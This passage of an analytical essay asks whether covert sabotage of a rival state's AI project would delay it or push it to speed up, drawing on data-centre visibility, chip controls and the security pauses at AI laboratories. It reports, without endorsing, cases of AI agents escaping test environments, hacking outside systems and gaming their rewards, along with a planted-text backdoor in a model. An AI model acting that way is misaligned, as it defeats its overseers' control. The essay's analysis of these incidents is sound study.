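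The Carnegie Endowment reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The industry has been open enough for outsiders to compile such figures, but the counts rely heavily on what companies announce. ChinaTalk chose a 400-megawatt Microsoft site in Wisconsin for its cost comparison partly because it had decent public information about the site, which suggests that other sites are harder to study. The article also mentions that a China Telecom information park in Inner Mongolia covers more than 10 million square feet, so some Chinese sites are not secret either.

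A smaller project would be much easier to hide. Aluminium smelters use hundreds of megawatts, so a state could put 50 megawatts of computers inside one without adding much to its electricity use. It could also rent or requisition part of an ordinary cloud data centre, where satellite images would show nothing unusual. Fifty megawatts would be too little to match Colossus 2 on the largest training runs, but it would be enough to run a great many copies of a model trained elsewhere.

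Dispersing training, or shifting from training models towards running them, would reduce the visibility that Barnett and Scher think a regime of threatened sabotage depends on. Rivals would still know roughly how much computing power a country had, but less and less about which of its buildings mattered.

### What a project can hide

The outside of a data centre reveals very little about the work inside. A typical site supports fewer than 200 local jobs after construction ends, according to a US Chamber of Commerce figure reported in Fortune, so there are few people to watch. The same chips can run a model for customers one week and train a new one the next. A rival would need spies, an intercepted message or the owner's cooperation to learn what a site is for.

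Capability is also easy to hide for a time. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered an unreleased system called Model 2. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, reports that the model scored 62.8 percent on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Outsiders know about the gap only because Anthropic disclosed it, in a report that described the situation a month before publication, and a company that wanted to mislead a rival could have kept quiet.

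*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most capable and potentially dangerous models are probably used out of public view, inside the companies that make them. They may include models built for their developers' own research or left without the usual safeguards. It adds that some may never be fully evaluated, in which case even the company would not know exactly what they could do. A foreign intelligence service that stole every test result would learn nothing from them about an untested model.

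However, a company that hid an AI project would have to keep it secret for years, and Anthropic failed to keep one product secret until its launch.

AI methods leak more easily than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways an attacker could get at the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. A thief has to move terabytes to steal a model, but a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a method. This knowledge is in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and RAND's full report calls it "far harder to contain" than weights.

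Thiergart said that some of the most valuable methods amount to a couple of lines of code, and gave the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. She also warned that stolen methods help an attacker plan better sabotage. Hiding its methods therefore protects a project both from imitation and from saboteurs who understand it well enough to spoil it without being noticed. Attackers' ignorance seems to have helped North Korea when American agents could not reach its nuclear programme's computers.

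Staff are the hardest part of a project to hide. Researchers change employers, talk to former colleagues and publish papers, and a sudden silence from a well-known group is itself a clue. The draft SL5 standard would restrict people in the most sensitive jobs even after they leave. A government could go further and keep its researchers at closed sites, as the superpowers did with their nuclear weapons scientists. However, Thiergart's doubts about moving engineers to the desert apply even more strongly to closed sites.

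Secrecy would also be a change for many Chinese laboratories. Thiergart noted in 2025 that China seemed to be releasing the weights of most of its models, which lets anyone measure what they can do. Rivals still cannot rule out that a laboratory is holding back a better model. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, American analysts would immediately lose one of their best sources, though the data centres would look the same as before.

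## Whether a sabotaged AI project would speed up

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a case of one state covertly sabotaging another's AI development. The closest evidence on how a target would respond comes from open attacks on data centres, security failures that AI companies caused themselves, and China's response to American chip controls.

### Accusations short of sabotage

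*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) accuses Beijing of both theft and sabotage, but nearly all its examples are thefts. Mahmood wrote it for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, and would surely have cited a case of sabotage had he known of one. Instead he warns that China "may soon" turn to it. The only step he thinks China has already taken to slow American progress is making researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek hand in their passports, which keeps talent at home but damages nothing. His example of tampering with a leading model is a Western researcher who, in 2025, planted text on the open internet that gave DeepSeek's R1 model a hidden flaw. The researcher was not acting for a state, and Mahmood does not claim that the flaw delayed DeepSeek.

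In September 2026, American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). Distillation narrows the leader's advantage without slowing the leader down.

The closest thing to a covert attempt to slow a rival is a set of influence operations that OpenAI attributed to people working for Beijing. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) describes how the operators tried to manipulate American debate about AI and technology policy while politicians of both parties were proposing limits on data centres. The sponsor was hidden, but the operations aimed to persuade voters rather than damage a programme. OpenAI also has an interest in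 portraying opposition to data centres as foreign.

Some states may be preparing for sabotage. American agencies warn that foreign hackers are gaining access to critical infrastructure networks so they can disrupt them in a crisis, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). Anthropic (2026) sorted the misuse of its models that it disrupted over eight months into seven categories, none of which was sabotage of AI development. But the list covers only people who used Anthropic's Claude models, so it would miss a saboteur with other tools.

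The lack of reported sabotage is weak evidence that none has happened, because developers can mistake sabotage for a bug and most companies are not required to report intrusions.

### Open attacks on data centres

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, by Connor Martin for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, whose American chips Russia cannot easily replace. Martin expects the strikes to set back Russian AI, which was already years behind.

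The effects of Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf have had more time to appear. In September Amazon concluded that it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the sites, but most customers had resumed work in other regions. The United Arab Emirates is reportedly reviewing its plan for Stargate UAE, an AI campus that Iran had threatened and that was originally planned to cover ten square miles. So the customers dispersed and the Emirates hesitated, and there is no sign that anyone sped up. Neither case involved a leading AI developer, and the Yandex strikes are too recent to judge.

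### What the laboratories did after their own agents escaped

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, isolated risky work from the internet, and extended its automatic monitoring of models that use tools. OpenAI acknowledged that this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

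In September another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error and briefly reached the internet. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. The pause lasted 11 days.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and it paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had made a larger effort before the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in early April the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work because it had decided that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Some researchers left model training to help, and product teams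 stopped developing most new features. Most teams met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

The April effort is the better guide to sabotage, because Anthropic was preparing for outside attackers. It hardened its systems and accepted a slower pace, much as Iran prepared Fordow before anyone bombed Natanz. But Anthropic chose when to do this and had not lost anything beforehand. A company that a rival's sabotage had just set back by three months might feel unable to spend another three on security.

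The pauses that followed the escapes are a poorer guide to how a sabotaged project would respond. Slowing down made sense when a company's own models were the danger, because it gave engineers time to contain them, whereas slowing down after foreign sabotage would give the attacker what it wanted. Competition limits restraint even without an attack. Market pressure will help determine how long such efforts last, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

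### How much speed is in reserve

Iran could start enriching to 60 percent within days of the Natanz explosion because it already had the centrifuges and uranium and needed only an order from its leaders. The leading AI companies were already racing one another in 2026, and their limits are mostly physical. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory that goes with them. A sabotaged developer that wanted more of either would have to compete with its rivals for the same output. New data centres also need power connections and months of construction. Capital is the easiest limit for a government to relax, but more money would not quickly increase the supply of chips.

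An AI company does have some reserves it could use to speed up. It could divert computing power from customers to training within days, though it would lose revenue. It could also drop some of its precautions. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in all, or about 7 percent of a year. Skipping them would have raised its pace by at most about 7 percent, because parts of the company kept working. Its monitoring also takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the model use that it covers. Dropping the monitoring would free that computing power, but a company that feared saboteurs would lose one way of noticing them.

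A national project that pooled the computers of several companies could offer far more, though nobody knows how much. Barnett and Scher leave open how large a lead the United States would gain by combining its computing power, and whether government projects move faster than private ones. They also ask whether states have ever sabotaged private companies. The campaigns against Iraq and Egypt include two examples, the French shipbuilder CNIM and Heinz Krug's firm in Munich. But both were contractors for a foreign government, and neither was in a race. An AI company would have a commercial reason to make up lost time whatever its government did.

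The two leading countries have different reserves:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Google alone has about five times China's total | About a fifth of Google's |
| Who holds it | Mainly a few very large companies | Dozens of developers and universities |
| State help already in use | Modest beside private spending | Power subsidies of up to half the cost; vouchers for computing time |
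| Likely gain from pooling | Smaller in proportion | Larger in proportion, from a much smaller base |
| Copying a leader | Little to copy | American models, where Chinese developers can reach them |

*The Chinese entries and the comparison with Google follow Mahmood.*

China has already begun to connect public and private data centres in a national network, and Mahmood thinks it might nationalise its AI industry. Sabotage could hasten nationalisation by persuading officials that scattered companies cannot protect themselves. But if Beijing is moving towards it anyway, sabotage would at most make it happen sooner.

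A developer that trails its rivals can recover from sabotage by copying them, an option the leader lacks. Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges with its models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three large Chinese developers. Mahmood argues that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones because their makers copy each new generation, though a lasting shortage of chips could also explain the steady gap. If he is right, a sabotaged Chinese developer could recover much of its loss by copying the next American release, but copying alone would not take it past the Americans. Sabotage of an American developer would then also slow the Chinese developers that copy it.

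### What China did about chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's purchases of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls are denial rather than sabotage, because Washington imposes them openly and they destroy nothing, but they are the best example of a state trying to hold back a rival's AI programme for years. China responded by investing in its own supply. Its national chip fund raised about 344 billion yuan (some $47 billion) in 2024. In 2023 China's Huawei sold a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, the country's largest chip foundry, which is mostly state-owned.

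China was already pursuing this aim before the 2022 controls. It set up the fund in 2014 and raised a second round in 2019, and the first two rounds together came to about as much as the third. The controls probably made the investment larger and more urgent.

The results are mixed. In early 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to put it ahead of most American companies, although a congressional committee concluded that DeepSeek had very likely copied OpenAI's models. Mahmood puts the American lead at about seven months in the spring of 2026, but he also cites an estimate that China's total AI computing power is a fifth of Google's. That total includes imported chips, so China's own supply must be smaller still. Investment has not made up for what the controls withheld, though China might have had even less computing power without it.

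An embargo also gives Chinese chip manufacturers guaranteed customers, because Chinese developers that cannot buy American chips have to buy Chinese ones. A developer whose data centre had been sabotaged would still want the best chips available, whoever sold them. Sabotage would therefore do much less to build up a rival's industry, unless it destroyed the rival's trust in foreign suppliers.

### When the response would outweigh the damage

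The formula for net delay can be applied to an AI project only with assumed values, three of which matter here besides the speed-up.

The delay, *d*, is measured in months and could be anything from a few days upwards. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to cheat, and it went back to a copy saved three days earlier. A developer that caught tampering as quickly would lose about as little time. At the other extreme, *America's Superintelligence Project* warned that attacks could disable a data centre for months, according to OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025). Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports the same warning and adds that some of the attacks would be relatively cheap. The table uses delays of one, three and six months.

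OpenAI's monitoring gives a rough starting point for *h*, the share of its pace that a project loses to added security. If all of a project's work were monitored model use, it would need 120 units of computing to do the work of 100, and would lose 17 percent of its pace. If half its work were monitored model use, it would lose 9 percent. Engineers' time would add to this loss, but for a project that already had such monitoring, only the security added after the sabotage would count. The table uses 5 and 15 percent for *h*.

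For the time remaining, *T*, it uses 12 and 24 months, since OpenAI hopes to have automated researchers by 2028.

| Months left (T) | Months lost (d) | Speed-up that cancels the delay, h = 5% | Speed-up that cancels the delay, h = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 14% | 27% |
| 12 | 3 | 32% | 47% |
| 12 | 6 | 58% | 76% |
| 24 | 1 | 10% | 23% |
| 24 | 3 | 18% | 32% |
| 24 | 6 | 32% | 47% |

Skipping pauses like OpenAI's would gain about 7 percent, less than any figure in the table, so a company that could do nothing else would finish late in every case. Diverting computers from customers might make up the delay in the milder cases, depending on how many computers the company had and how long it could do without the revenue.

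Pooling a country's AI computing power could be enough in nearly all of these cases. Suppose the leading American company holds a third of its country's AI computing power and the leading Chinese company a tenth of China's. Suppose also that a project's pace grows with the square root of its computing power, so that four times as many chips make it twice as fast. Pooling would then make the American project 73 percent faster and the Chinese one more than three times as fast. These estimates are generous because they ignore the difficulty of combining different chips at distant sites.

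But a government needs time to pass laws, take over computers and merge teams. In the meantime the project runs at its old pace, less the security cost. With three months lost and a security cost of 15 percent, the merger would have to be complete within the following times for the project to finish no later than it would have without the sabotage:

| | 12 months left | 24 months left |
|---|---|---|
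| American project, 73% faster after pooling | 4 months | 13 months |
| Chinese project, 216% faster after pooling | 9 months | 20 months |

*Counted from the sabotage, with all computing power arriving at once. The shares of computing power are assumptions, not estimates.*

The Chinese project gains more time to organise only because it starts with a smaller share of its country's computers. Even if it pooled all of them, it would have only a fifth of Google's computing power, so it would probably have further to go to reach the same goal.

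A national project would also be harder to protect, since it would be a more tempting target and would bring together staff from companies with different habits. If the merger raised *h* from 15 to 30 percent, the American project with 12 months left could not make up the delay even if the merger took only a day. The project with 24 months left would have less than six months to complete the merger instead of 13.

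On these figures, acceleration would outweigh the damage if the government had a large reserve that it had left unused until the sabotage and then drew on quickly, while the goal was still distant. If two countries were already close to an all-out race, sabotage would mostly just delay the victim. Iraq's programme grew so much after 1981 because it had so little organisation before.

### When AI speeds its own research

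All this assumes steady progress. If AI systems took over more of the research, each month might bring more progress than the last. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that a small gap in time could then become a large gap in capability.

Suppose two projects are level when sabotage stops one of them for three months, after which it resumes at its old pace. The table shows how far behind the sabotaged project would be, measured in months of work at that pace.

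| Time since the attack | Steady pace | Pace doubles every year | Pace doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 12 months | 3 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 24 months | 3 | 11 | 41 |

In every column, the sabotaged project reaches any given level exactly three months after its rival. The formula for net delay therefore still gives the right date, as long as *T* and *d* count months on the project's own accelerating path. But the three-month lag matters more as the projects speed up. After two years of the fastest growth, the rival would be ahead by more than three years of work at the original pace. Shortages of chips and power might slow both projects long before then.

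A government that expected its AI research to become much faster would have much more reason to use its reserves at once, including the ones that endanger safety. Once research was four times as fast, a two-week pause for testing would give up eight weeks of progress at the old pace. Attackers would also have more to gain, so an attempt would be more likely just when the target was least willing to slow down.

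### What haste would do to safety

Haste can make AI systems more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to cheat if one of its practice tasks has a loophole. Anthropic admits that by the spring of 2026 it was producing these tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped changing them for about a month and in that time found problems in more than a tenth of those in use.

Anthropic then tested what the checks were preventing by deliberately training a model on 80 real tasks that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its restricted environment, attacked outside systems and was willing to interfere with its own reward. Anthropic's ordinary models did not do this to the same degree. The experiment exaggerates the effect, because a project in a hurry would not train only on its worst tasks,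 but these checks are an obvious thing to cut when a project has lost three months.

Secrecy would also shut out people who find problems. In October 2026 the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A government project hiding from foreign saboteurs might not let in outside evaluators or notify victims.

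Security can prevent accidents as well as theft. A network that blocks outbound traffic by default makes it harder for a spy to copy a model and for a model to reach the internet. When OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research environments, the agents found unknown software flaws and got out onto the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed the flaws, which might also have let a foreign intruder move between its systems. A company that searched for such flaws after sabotage would make both accidents and theft less likely.

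This argument covers only part of the danger. Anthropic's July incidents happened in a testing partner's environment, where somebody had left internet access open, so stronger defences at Anthropic would not have stopped them. Confinement also only limits what a model can reach and does not remove its willingness to cheat.

A sabotaged project under pressure would probably keep its networks isolated, because it could justify isolation as protection against the next attack. Outside evaluators would be among the first to lose access to the model, because they take time and are strangers.
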